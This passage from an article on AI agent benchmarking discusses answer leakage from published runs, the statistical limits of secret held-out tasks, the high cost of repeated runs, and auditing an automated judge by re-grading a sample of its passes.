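Published runs can also leak answers. A successful run shows how to solve the task, and a later agent may find it through a search engine or learn it in training. HAL encrypts its records, which keeps the answers away from automated crawlers. But its website explains how to decrypt the records, so a developer who wants to train on them still can.

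Keeping some tasks secret offers stronger protection, because the benchmark's maintainers can check whether an agent does much worse on those than on the public ones. The secrecy doesn't last, because an agent has to read a task to attempt it, and a company that runs the agent on its own servers can find the instructions in its logs. The comparison is also imprecise. With 300 public tasks, 100 secret ones and a success rate around 70%, only a gap of more than about ten percentage points would be clear evidence that the agent had benefited from seeing the public tasks.

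Repeated runs are often the largest expense. Kapoor and colleagues report that one test on Online-Mind2Web cost more than $450 on average, and they left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. HAL has since warned that some of its recorded costs are twice the true amount, but many research groups still could not afford five runs of an expensive agent.

An audit is cheaper. Re-grading 120 runs would cost about $1,400 at the rate Careerflow charges for a full set. A team that can't afford that could start by re-grading 30 randomly chosen passes for $350. If 13% of the judge's passes were wrong, as in the 600-run example, the team would have a 98% chance of finding at least one wrong pass.
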